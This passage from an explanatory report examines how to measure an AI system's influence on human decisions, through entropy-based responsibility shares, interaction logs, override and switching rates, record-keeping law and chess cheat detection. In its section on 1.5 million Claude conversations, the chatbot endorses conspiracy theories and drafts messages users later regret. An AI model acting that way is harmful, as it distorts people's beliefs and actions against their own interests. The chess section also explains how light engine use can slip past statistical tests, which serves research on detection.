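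The verdict also depends on how much detail the investigator includes in describing the case. If the model distinguishes a refusal on one ground from a refusal on both, Halpern's modified definition makes each ground a full cause. Halpern considers this reasonable, since someone who includes such detail presumably cares how the outcome came about, but admits knowing no convincing way to prove any definition right. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the two main theories in this tradition violate a principle any good theory should respect. Another approach counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of facts that was sufficient for the outcome.

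The but-for test is better suited to a claimant who wants compensation for a lost award, and actual causation to one who complains about how the officer reached her decision. The two tests also need different evidence. In the ministry's trial, up to 45 of every 60 refusals made with a summary would have happened without it, and these count as unaffected. In some of them, the officer may still have used only the summary. Finding those cases requires evidence of what she read and when.

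### Measuring the human share

Some questions call for a share instead of a yes or no, such as how much a human reviewer contributes to a partly automated process. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure based on entropy. Entropy expresses uncertainty in bits, with 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. If $Z$ is the final decision and $Y$ is the system's output, then

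$\text{human share} = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$

The denominator is the uncertainty about the decision for someone who doesn't know the system's output, and the numerator is the uncertainty that remains once they know it. A share of 0 means the output completely determines the decision, and a share of 1 means the two are unrelated.

Suppose an AI recommends refusal for 50 of 100 claims and approval for the other 50. The officer follows it 90% of the time, refusing 45 of the first 50 and five of the others. She refuses half of all claims, so $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is

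$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$

Her share is therefore 47%, although she departs from the AI in only one claim in ten.

This number measures how much of the decision could not have been predicted from the system's output, whether the predictable part comes from influence or from shared good sense. An officer who never looks at the recommendation but independently agrees with it 90% of the time also gets 47%, and one who ignores the file and tosses a coin gets 100%. Hiding the recommendation from some officers at random, as in the Wisconsin trial, would partly correct for this. If those officers matched it 80% of the time, their share would be 72%, and the 25-point drop among officers who saw it would be a better sign of the AI's effect.

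In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students used the height of a rectangle to judge whether a factory item was defective, while a red or green light showed an automatic classifier's verdict. The researchers controlled how well the students and the classifier could tell defective items from intact ones. In the table, a "weak" student or classifier could get about 69% of items right alone, and a "strong" one about 87%.

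| Student | Classifier | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The prediction assumes that people combine the two sources of information perfectly. It failed badly only for weak students with a strong classifier. These students overrated their own ability and would have done better by just following the light. Their large share mostly reflected poor judgement, so a regulator who demanded a high human share could make decisions worse.

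The students' ratings of their own contribution followed the measured pattern fairly well, unlike many of the self-reports described earlier. The students had advantages that the book shoppers lacked, including a visible verdict, feedback after every item and 100 items with each classifier. But their ratings seemed to depend more on how good they thought the classifier was than on how much they had contributed.

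The human share also depends on the role an organisation gives the system. In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025), 400 people did a similar task, and they tended to contribute less when they supervised automation that made the decisions than when it only advised them.

These shares don't apply to a single decision, because entropy describes a pattern over many cases. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added two measures for single events. One compares the probability a person should reach from all the information with the probabilities implied by the system alone and by the person's own information alone. In their example, a warning system's alert implies a 72% chance of a real threat, the operator's own observation implies 1%, and the two together imply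 8%. The combined figure is much closer to the operator's, so the operator's share of the information is 79%.

The other measure rates how reasonable the action was. Ignoring the alert scores 100%, even though the threat turns out to be real. Both measures assume an ideal operator who weighs the evidence correctly. A real operator who ignored the alert out of habit would get the same scores, so the measures are better suited to judging blame than to finding out what influenced someone.

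### What would narrow the bounds

Personal history can help a great deal. *Causes of Effects* (2021) notes that restricting the data to people who share a person's characteristics normally narrows the limits, as long as the AI did not affect those characteristics. An investigator should therefore use what the shopper liked before the chat, not what she said she liked afterwards.

Suppose, using numbers from an example by Dawid and colleagues, that half of a bookshop's shoppers arrive undecided, and persuasion raises their rate of sponsored choices from 12% to 60%. The other half arrive with a book in mind, and persuasion lowers their rate from 24% to 12%. The overall rate doubles from 18% to 36%, so the probability that persuasion caused a persuaded buyer's sponsored choice is at least 0.5. This lower limit rises to 0.8 if she is known to have been undecided and falls to zero if she had a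 book in mind. Even if nobody knows which kind of buyer she was, the limit is 0.67, because persuasion put some shoppers off and so must have won over more of the others to double the overall rate.

Knowing how the AI influences people can lower the upper limit. In another of their examples, a cause acts only through one intermediate step, and data on that step narrow the range from 0.60–1 to 0.60–0.76.

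Records of people who chose whether to use the AI can add to what a trial shows. Tian and Pearl show this with a deliberately contrived drug case. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 without it, so the trial alone suggests that the drug was needed for at least 12.5% of deaths among users. Outside the trial, 1,000 people chose the drug and two died, while 1,000 avoided it and 28 died. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The people who avoided it already account for all 28, so the drug must have caused both deaths among its users. An agency could do the same calculation if it had a trial of its summaries and records of comparable officers who chose when to open them.

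When one person makes repeated decisions, a trial can be run on that person alone. If summaries were randomly assigned to the officer's claims, and she refused 70 of 100 with a summary and 20 of 100 without, the lower limit for her refusals would be 71%, far above the ministry's 25%. This calculation assumes that she stays much the same throughout. Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, warn of a "Responsibility Cliff" because the automation's influence in their model is sensitive to changes in a person's abilities, such as from fatigue. Her average over a year might therefore be a poor guide to a decision she makes at the end of a long shift.

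A first answer recorded before the advice is even more informative. Suppose that half of the officers who first decide to grant a claim switch to refusal after an AI recommends it, while only 5% switch after a second look without AI. If an officer switched after the AI's advice, the probability that the advice caused the switch is then at least 90%. The medical studies described earlier didn't measure how often people switch without AI, because they had no comparison group.

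Where nobody recorded a first answer, investigators can run an experiment on similar people. Tian and Pearl recommend this for a patient whose history sets him apart from everyone in the original trial. For the disputed disability claim, a tribunal could give the same file to 40 comparable officers who have never seen it, and include the original summary for 20 of them, chosen at random. If 18 of the 20 with the summary refused the claim, and three of the 20 without it did, the lower limit would be 83%. With so few officers, chance error means the limit could be anywhere from about 52% to 94%. The officer who made the real decision might also be one of the few who would have refused after reading the whole file without the summary.

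## What interaction logs show

A tribunal can give the AI's original summary to a fresh group of officers only if someone kept a copy. Organisations keep such material in interaction logs, time-stamped records of what a person asked, what the AI answered and what the person did next. Logs don't depend on anyone's memory, and they cover ordinary working decisions rather than ones made for an experiment.

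### What a useful log contains

Suppose the benefits office has this log for the disability claim in the opening example:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.04 | Summary appears on the officer's screen (full text and model version stored) |
| 10.09 | Officer opens the claim file at page 3, the assessment record |
| 10.12 | Officer closes the file |
| 10.13 | Officer asks the AI to draft a refusal letter (prompt stored) |
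| 10.14 | Draft of 220 words appears (full text stored) |
| 10.29 | Officer saves an edited letter that keeps 198 of those words |
| 10.31 | Officer issues the refusal |

The log should include the full text of the summary, because without it nobody could tell that the summary left out the hospital letter. It should also include the model version, since the same file may produce a different summary after an update. Finally, it should record when the output reached the screen, because a summary that nobody opened can't have influenced anyone.

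A log needs to record the full final decision, not just whether it matched the AI's. Ben-Michael and colleagues explain that judges in the Wisconsin bail trial could impose monitoring, drug tests or stay-away orders as well as cash bail. A log that recorded only whether the judge required cash would miss any effect of the score on those conditions.

The officer's log lacks the most valuable entry, which is a judgment recorded before she saw the summary.

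### Order, time and text

The order of events can rule out influence, as it would if the officer had entered her refusal before the summary appeared at 10.04. Here the summary came first, so it could have influenced her. But the time stamp shows only when she entered her decision, and she may have made up her mind before the summary appeared.

The log also records how long she spent on each part of the case. She had a sixty-page file open for three minutes, or three seconds a page, so she can't have read it all on that screen. She may have read a printed copy, though, and an open file doesn't prove that anyone was reading it. Her speed doesn't prove that she decided badly either, since faster reviewing was not associated with worse results in quality checks in the Home Office pilot. A record of which pages she opened is more useful than the total time. If the hospital letter is on page 41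 and she never opened that page, the claimant has a specific complaint.

For text, researchers often use the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Suppose the AI drafts "The claimant missed two assessments without good reason" and the officer changes "without" to "with". The edit distance is one word out of eight, but she has reversed the meaning. Conversely, an officer could rewrite every sentence of a draft and keep its conclusion.

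Doctors' replies to patients show why heavy editing is hard to interpret. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. The low use limits the AI's possible influence on the replies overall, but the edits don't show whether a doctor who corrected the wording also reconsidered the advice.

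Comparing drafts is possible only if someone has kept the first one, as California now requires for some police reports. According to Aleshire & Wynder's *SB 524*, the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers reports whose narrative an AI drafts from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. According to AGORA's summary of the law, police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. The digital-rights group EFF supported the rule because it would let judges and defence lawyers see which parts the officer wrote. EFF had complained that existing technology was deliberately built to hide this. Even with both versions, a lawyer can't tell whether the officer kept an AI-written sentence because he remembered the event that way or because he had just read it.

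### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of an AI's recommendations that the human decision-maker rejects or changes. It is easy to calculate, but a very low rate doesn't prove that decision-makers just do what the AI recommends. Like any count of agreement, it doesn't measure how often they would have reached the same conclusions anyway.

Suppose an officer overrides 3% of an AI's recommendations, so 97 of every 100 decisions match the AI. If 80 would have matched without it, the AI changed at least 17 decisions. If 97 would have matched anyway, it may have changed none.

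These figures again assume that the AI never pushes her away from its recommendation. Each override that was a reaction against the AI adds two changed decisions, the override itself and one more that the AI must have won over to give the same total. For yes-or-no decisions, this gives the following ranges:

| Override rate | Would have agreed unaided | Decisions the AI changed, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
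| 3% | 80% | 17 to 23 |
| 3% | 90% | 7 to 13 |
| 3% | 97% | 0 to 6 |
| 20% | 60% | 20 to 60 |

The officer in the last row overrides the AI far more often than the others, yet the AI changed at least 20% of her decisions. A manager who ranked officers' independence by their override rates could therefore get the order backwards.

An override can also hide influence. If an officer would have awarded £90 a week, sees a recommendation of £60 and awards £70, the log records an override even though the AI lowered the award by £20. Officers may also accept recommendations they disagree with because overriding is slow or looks bad. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding not harm employees' careers where managers measure staff by the number of cases they complete.

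Changes in the override rate over time are more informative, provided that the cases and the model stay similar. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson (2018), who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. An average over the whole period would have obscured this shift. Knowing the model version also helps, because an update that makes recommendations more sensible can lower the override rate even if officers behave as before.

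### Finding out what officials would have done alone

None of these calculations includes how often the official would have agreed with the AI unaided. An agency can measure this by having officials enter a provisional decision before the software shows the AI's recommendation. Suppose the two officers who both override the AI 3% of the time never abandon a provisional decision that matches the AI's recommendation. The first initially disagreed with the AI in 20 cases and switched to its recommendation in 17, a switching rate of 85%. The second initially disagreed in three cases and never switched.

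A switching rate covers only cases where the first decision differs from the AI's advice, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) applies the same restriction. The log can help detect officers who treat the first decision as a formality, since someone who enters "refuse" four seconds after opening a sixty-page file has not given a considered view.

Another remedy is to withhold the AI's recommendation from a random sample of cases, as the Wisconsin researchers did. An office that decides 5,000 claims a year and withholds the recommendation in 500 could estimate the average gap across its staff, which was 17 points for the first officer, to within about three and a half points either way.

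As in the bail trials, officers may apply what they learn from the AI to cases without it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes how a judge who sees scores in only some cases might instead ignore them all to stay consistent. Either response shrinks the measured difference, so the sample may not show how people would behave if the AI were always there. Assigning some officers to work entirely without the AI avoids the problem but requires many more officers, because some are stricter than others.

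An agency can also plant, for example, 50 wrong recommendations among an officer's cases and count how many she accepts. If she accepts 20, her rate is 40%, but she might have made some of those mistakes without the AI. If similar officers without the AI get 10% of the same cases wrong, the AI accounts for about 30 percentage points. The method requires cases with a known right answer, and someone has to correct the planted errors before they reach a real claimant. Officers who know about the test may also become more careful, which makes the result less typical of ordinary work.

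Human review matters most when the AI is wrong, and planted errors test that situation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. It also recommends including known-wrong cases in training.

All these tests measure what an official would do without the AI now, which may differ from what she would have done if the office had never introduced it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising a capable system weakens the skills needed to supervise it. After two years of reading summaries, an official's unaided decisions might match the AI's more often than they once did, because she has learned to judge cases as it does or has lost her own way of judging them. A test at that point would understate how much the AI had changed her decisions, so an agency should measure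 how often its officials' unaided decisions match the AI's before it introduces the system.

### A million and a half conversations

When people consult a chatbot about their own lives, there is usually no case file, formal recommendation or recorded override, so researchers have only the text of the conversation. The largest study of such conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The research team came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and other institutions, including the University of Toronto.

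The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion:

- **Reality distortion** leaves a person with false beliefs, for example when the AI confirms an unfounded suspicion that colleagues are spying on them.
- **Value judgment distortion** replaces a person's own sense of right and wrong with the AI's, for example when they ask it to rule on whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion** leads a person to act against their own values, for example by sending a message that the AI wrote and that doesn't express what they feel.

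The researchers studied 1.5 million private conversations using Clio, a tool that uses language models to analyse conversations, because reading them all themselves would have been slow and intrusive. A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion, then wrote a short description of what happened in each conversation. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group with illustrative phrases instead of users' exact words.

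Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use.

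An AI, Claude, rated these conversations with an AI, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because it counts a rating of "severe" as agreement when a person chose "moderate". Small error rates can also distort counts of rare events. If the system wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 3,000 as severe, about 500 of the roughly 1,100 severe cases would be mistakes. On the other hand, the first screening step missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

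### Potential and outcomes

*Who's in Charge?* mostly measures the potential for distortion because a transcript seldom shows a user's real values or what they did next. For example, a person can ask a chatbot for a break-up message, receive one, and not send it. The researchers compare this potential to that of a doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions. The doctor is in a position to cause harm, but whether they do depends on whether they act in the patient's interest.

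In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, the researchers looked for signs that a user had adopted or acted on a false belief, or had regretted an action. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations (about 720) and of actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). They found no actual distortion of value judgments.

In one group of about 50 cases, the AI had drafted or coached messages that people sent to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Many said they had sent the message, and they often regretted it at once, with remarks like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another group of about 50, users adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had endorsed. They appeared to act on these theories, for example by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages, and most still believed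 them when the conversation ended.

The regretted messages are good evidence of uptake, since the draft and the user's report of sending it are in the same transcript, but weaker evidence of counterfactual influence. Someone in the middle of a break-up might have written something just as regrettable alone, and "it wasn't me" is a self-report made when it was tempting to blame the AI. The researchers think their counts are probably too low, because many people never return to a chat to describe what happened. That seems right for this kind of harm, though classification errors could make the counts too high or too low.

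The study also looked only for influence that distorts. It would not count a user who took good advice about a mortgage and was glad of it, however much the advice changed the decision. The study therefore doesn't show that AI shapes decisions in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

Users' ratings could not replace this evidence. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave above-average approval to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which they had actually adopted false beliefs. Approval fell well below average only where there were signs that users' actions or value judgments had actually been distorted, and those signs often included regret. A company that looked for harmful influence by finding unhappy users would therefore miss people who still believed what the AI had told them.

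### Influence outside the log

*Who's in Charge?* treats each conversation separately. If a user got advice on Monday, acted on it on Tuesday and described the result in a new chat on Friday, the researchers could not connect the two chats. An employer's log has a similar gap when the decision comes after the chat ends. The log may contain a question about a dismissal, but the dismissal itself is recorded in another system or happened in a meeting. The organisation can link the two records only if the employee entered a case number.

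People also use AI where their organisation keeps no log. An officer whose office tool is slow might photograph a page and ask a chatbot about it on her own phone, and her decision would then appear unassisted in the office's log. If an agency used such logs to compare "AI" and "non-AI" cases, some of the "non-AI" cases would have involved AI, which would usually make its effect look smaller. Deleted chats cause the same problem, and they may not be a random sample, since people have most reason to delete conversations that would embarrass them.

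AI influence can also pass through other people. A team leader might ask a chatbot how to treat missed assessments and tell ten officers to follow the answer. None of the officers' logs would show any AI use, although the AI affected all their cases. An investigator would have to trace the instruction to its source through interviews and emails as well as chat records.

A complete log of an official tool can show that a person used it, but if the log is empty, the person may still have used AI elsewhere.

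### Duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu). Suppliers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The same minimum applies to organisations that use the systems (European Commission, *Article 26*).

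As of December 2026, these duties do not apply. The European Union postponed them that year to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems in service before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

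Even a lawful log may not show whether the AI substantially shaped the decision. The Act requires logs to record events relevant to finding risks and monitoring how the system operates. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the log must include the time of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. It doesn't explicitly require a record of what an official thought before seeing the AI's answer. A compliance checklist for recruiters, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), goes further than the logging rule by including a question about how an organisation logs and traces overrides. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short if a claimant learns about the AI only on appeal.

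Public-records laws impose separate, conflicting duties on officials. In the United States, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memo from August 2026, tells federal agencies that using AI does not by itself create a record they must keep. Whether material counts as a record depends on such things as whether the agency relied on it in a decision, shared it or put it into its own systems. A chat that only remains on ChatGPT's or Claude's servers is not necessarily a record. Officials may also destroy an "intermediary" record once they have used it to create another record.

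Under this rule, an agency must keep a chat if it informed a decision, but investigators may need the chat to find out whether it did. The official who used the chat is best placed to classify it, but people often misjudge what influenced them. The scale is large, since an official counted more than 3.4 million AI users across government in May, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

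State rules on officials' AI chats range from requiring disclosure to allowing deletion. In North Carolina, UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* concludes that the public-records law covers the prompts officials write for their work and the answers they receive. The Kentucky Attorney General's *25-ORD-365* treats employees' ChatGPT histories like preliminary notes, which officials may keep or destroy. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that a February 2026 ruling by Pennsylvania's open-records agency probably made many state employees' chats unavailable to the public.

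*Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, from Britain's information regulator, the ICO, states that prompts and answers from work are open to information requests if the authority holds them. It also states that staff must search an AI tool's stored conversations when a request covers them. In Australia, the Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* tells public bodies to document all interactions with generative AI, even when they use it only as an assistant.

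### The privacy cost

A log detailed enough to reveal influence also contains a lot about the people in it. The benefits officer's prompts would include the claimant's medical history, and her time stamps would let a manager monitor her minute by minute. The National Archives memo gives the example of an agency using an employee's AI log to investigate suspected misconduct. Consumer chats can be even more sensitive. In *Who's in Charge?*, about one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis.

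People the user didn't expect can also read stored logs. The law firm Spencer Fane warns in *Prompts and Production* (2026) that opponents in a lawsuit can demand prompts, outputs and usage logs like any other electronic record. Courts and journalists have already obtained officials' chats. Employees who know this may move to private accounts, so stricter logging could leave an agency with less complete evidence.

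Automated analysis such as Clio's intrudes less on users' privacy, because researchers can study patterns without reading the conversations, but it also limits what anyone can check. *Who's in Charge?* reports that the summaries of grouped conversations did not always match the transcripts. A claimant also can't use a group summary, because it doesn't describe any individual case.

An agency could keep different parts of a log for different periods. It needs only the recommendation, the first and final decisions and the times to calculate override and switching rates, and it could keep these records for years without names. The full prompts and outputs carry most of the privacy risk, and the agency could delete them once the time for appeal has passed. Until then, the claimant in the disability case needs the full text, because rates and time stamps would not show that the summary left out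 his hospital letter.

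## Comparing decisions with what an AI would have chosen

When there is no log to check, an investigator can compare the person's choices with the ones an AI would probably have made. Agreement alone proves little, so the investigator also needs to know how often unaided people of the same skill agree with the AI. If the person agrees with the AI far more often than unaided people do, that is some evidence of AI involvement.

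This method is most developed in chess. Chess programs, known as engines, are stronger than the best human players and run on a phone, so a player can cheat by looking up a move. Tournament games have a complete record of moves, and each player has a rating that measures skill from past results.

### The chess test step by step

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan developed the method that the International Chess Federation, FIDE, uses. According to *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025), the method starts from how often a player of a given rating is expected to choose the engine's top move. The expected rate rises only from 39% at a rating of 1400 to about 50% at 2100 and 61% at 2800, roughly the level of the world's best players. A match rate of 60% is therefore normal for a top grandmaster but remarkable for a club player.

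These are averages, and some positions have one obvious move that almost anyone would find. The full test therefore makes a separate prediction for every position. Let $\delta_i$ be how much worse the engine rates move $i$ than the best move, and let $p_1$ and $p_i$ be the chances that the player picks the best move and move $i$. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, the slides of a talk by Regan, gives the relation

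$p_i = p_1^{\exp\left((\delta_i/s)^c\right)}$

where the chances for all the moves must add up to 1. The number $s$ is the player's sensitivity, and a lower value means that the player notices smaller differences between moves. The number $c$ is consistency, and a higher value means fewer big mistakes.

Suppose a position has three possible moves, and the second and third are worse than the best by 0.1 and 0.4 pawns. For a player with $s = 0.1$ and $c = 0.5$, the formula gives a 65% chance of playing the best move, 31% for the second and 4% for the third. For a weaker player with $s = 0.4$ and the same $c$, the chances are 51%, 33% and 16%.

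The next step is to count how many times the player actually chose the engine's first move and compare this with the prediction. If $M$ is the number of matches and $r_i$ is the predicted chance of a match in position $i$, the standardised gap, or z-score, is

$z = \frac{M - \sum r_i}{\sqrt{\sum r_i(1 - r_i)}}$

as Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write it. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. If a player has a 50% chance of a match in each of 400 positions, the expected number is 200 and the typical deviation is 10. With 225 matches the z-score is 2.5, and with 250 it is 5. Over only 100 positions, the player would need 75 matches to reach 5, so the test works much better on a whole tournament than on a single game.

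The full test takes hours of computing per game, so Regan first screens tournaments with a quicker test based on broad averages. A player who looks suspicious in the screening often looks normal after the full test, because the positions were unusually clear-cut. Similarly, an officer who got a run of easy claims would agree with an AI unusually often.

### The federation's thresholds

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) approve only Regan's method. It combines z-scores for matches with the engine's favourite move, for moves the engine rates as equal to that favourite, and for the average value the player's moves lost. The table shows the thresholds for the combined score. The chance in the first row comes from the bell curve.

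| Use of the score | Threshold | How often an honest player would reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Support for other evidence, such as a hidden phone | 2.50 | 1 in about 160 |
| Sole evidence in online chess | 4.25 | 1 in almost 100,000 |
| Sole evidence in chess played in person | 5.00 | 1 in almost 3.5 million |

A player who scores above either of the two higher thresholds is presumed to have cheated and has to prove their innocence. These thresholds have to be very strict because so few of the players tested are cheating.

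### When few people had help

Suppose a test flags half of the people who used an AI and 1 in 1,000 of those who did not. An investigator applies it to 100,000 people, 100 of whom used an AI. The test flags 50 of those 100, but it also flags about 100 of the other 99,900, so only about a third of the people it flags used an AI.

In general, if $b$ is the share of people who had help, $d$ the share of them the test detects and $f$ the false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged person had help is

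$\frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f(1 - b)}$

FIDE needs a higher threshold for games played in person because the share $b$, called the base rate, is lower there. Regan estimates that about 1 in 50 players cheats online, but only 1 in 5,000 to 10,000 in person. If the test detects half of all cheats, the online threshold of 4.25 gives about 1,000 correct flags for each false one, which agrees with FIDE's own estimate. In person, with 1 cheat in 10,000 players, the same threshold would give only about five correct flags for each false one. Raising the threshold to 5.00 would increase that to about 170, assuming the test still detects half of the cheats.

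The base rate also explains why a much lower score is enough when there is other evidence. A score of 2.5 is weak evidence of cheating for a player picked at random from a large tournament, since about one honest player in 160 reaches it. A player caught with a hidden phone is much more likely to have cheated, so a modest score adds to a strong case.

Where AI use is common, the main problem is that the test misses many people who used an AI. In the peer-review trial at ICML 2026, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. At that rate, the test would correctly flag 11,250 of the 100,000 people and wrongly flag only 78, but it would miss another 11,250 who had used an AI. Investigators seldom know the true rate of AI use, and without it they can't say how likely it is that a flagged person used an AI.

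### Help on a few moves

The match rate is an average, so a player who looks up only a few moves barely changes it. Turk and Polson simulated players who got engine help only after the hardest positions in 40-move games, and tried to detect them over 40 games. Their test detected almost none of the players with five or fewer assisted moves per game, 15% of those with eight, 79% of those with 12, and all of those with 20.

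Their test looks for accuracy that rises just after a position becomes difficult, whereas honest players tend to get worse in hard positions. To show what averages miss, they rearranged simulated honest games so that the best moves came where they were hardest to find. The number of moves matching the engine's choice stayed the same, so Regan's z-score did not change and did no better than guessing. Their own test could often tell the rearranged games from the honest ones. However, they had built this timing pattern into the simulated cheats, and a real player would also have to play some weaker moves elsewhere to keep the average unchanged. The result shows that this kind of cheating could escape Regan's z-score in principle, but doesn't measure how many real players cheat this way.

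A few assisted moves can still decide a game. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) found that in games between engines, one assisted move raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82, where 1 is a win. The amount of AI use a statistical test can detect is therefore a poor guide to how much the AI mattered. An officer who consults a chatbot on only the three hardest claims of the month would match its choices about as often as before, even if its advice reversed all three decisions.

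### Disputed accusations, 2022 to 2026

Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, made his suspicions about the grandmaster Hans Niemann public in 2022. According to TIME, Regan analysed Niemann's recent play and found it within the expected range for his rating, but did not exonerate him. A normal score can't clear anyone, because the test misses light use. It could also miss a player who had help at every event, because the extra wins would raise their rating, and with it the match rate that the test treats as normal.

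In October 2024, officials at the Spanish Team Championship found a phone in a toilet. The grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko admitted hiding it and using it to open the chess site Lichess during a game, but denied that this had affected his play. FIDE's *Case no. 6/2024* (2025) reports that his z-score passed 2.5 with one engine but not with any of the newer ones. The phone and his confession proved that he had used a device, and the judges found him guilty of attempted cheating, which the rules punish as cheating. They could not conclude that he had played engine moves, but added that the statistics "do not exonerate" him.

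According to FIDE's appeal decision (2025), its fair-play officials argued that one game looked more suspicious when considered alone, because three of eight tests exceeded 2.5. But they accepted that nobody may pick out one game and ignore the other tests. On appeal, FIDE revoked his grandmaster title and kept the three-year ban, with one year suspended.

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik relied on weaker statistics in a long public campaign against online cheating. In November 2023 he suggested that Hikaru Nakamura's run of 45.5 points from 46 online games was too improbable to be honest. Turk and Polson call this the prosecutor's fallacy, which is mistaking the small chance that an innocent person would get a result for the chance that a person who got it is innocent. They cite an earlier analysis, co-written by Polson, that estimated a probability of about 99.6% that Nakamura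 had not cheated.

Long winning streaks are also to be expected when a strong player plays many games. If a player wins 90% of games against weaker opponents, the chance of winning any particular 46 in a row is only about 0.8%, but over 20,000 games the player should have about 16 winning streaks of at least that length. Anyone who searches the record for a striking streak will therefore find one. Regan gives a similar example from 2023, when a player rated in the 1400s had an extreme score in his screening but won only four points from nine games. With nearly 100,000 results to screen each year, some honest players will look extraordinary by chance.

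In July 2026, FIDE's ethics commission banned Kramnik from its competitions for two years, with the second year suspended, because of how he had publicised his suspicions. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) summarises the expert evidence. One expert applied Kramnik's own settings to the top 50 blitz players on the site Chess.com and found that their streaks were normal. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the games he examined by Nakamura or by Daniel Naroditsky, another player Kramnik had publicly questioned. FIDE says the commission did not decide whether Kramnik's method was scientifically valid because he had not fully disclosed it. *Chess federation suspends former world champion* (Brown, 2026) reports that Kramnik maintained that publishing accurate statistics was not an accusation and said he would appeal.

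The case also shows that a false or unproven accusation can harm the person accused. David Navara, one of the players concerned, reported panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. The commission observed that those responsible for the other detection systems do not use them to publish data about named individuals. An employer who screened staff for hidden AI use would also have to choose between investigating confidentially and publishing a list of suspects.

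### Two dials and a hidden landscape

Chess engines have a known style and decades of games to compare with. *Detecting AI Assistance in Abstract Complex Tasks* (King, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detection can work without knowing anything about how the AI chooses. The data came from an experiment in which 398 online workers turned two dials to find the setting with the highest value. Each dial had 24 positions, giving 576 combinations. The values formed a hidden landscape, like the heights on a map, and workers could learn the value of a combination only by trying it.

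Each person searched four landscapes, two alone and two with an AI helper. In each pair, one landscape had a single peak and the other had four. The helper used a version of simulated annealing, a standard search method that tries many changes at first and gradually settles on the best area it has found. Even trained observers could not tell the assisted searches from the solo ones.

King and colleagues turned each search into a 24-by-24-pixel picture showing which points the person had tried and how high they were. They added layers that marked each move as exploitation if it was within two steps of a point already tried, or exploration if it was further away. Further layers recorded which dial the person had turned for the longer moves. A separate sequence preserved the order of exploration and exploitation. They trained neural networks on 80% of the searches and tested them on the remaining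 20%, repeating this 100 times with different random divisions.

The best network classified 86.6% of the test searches correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. It was a smaller version of a standard image network and did better than the full version, which had about 70 times as many adjustable values and too little data to train them.

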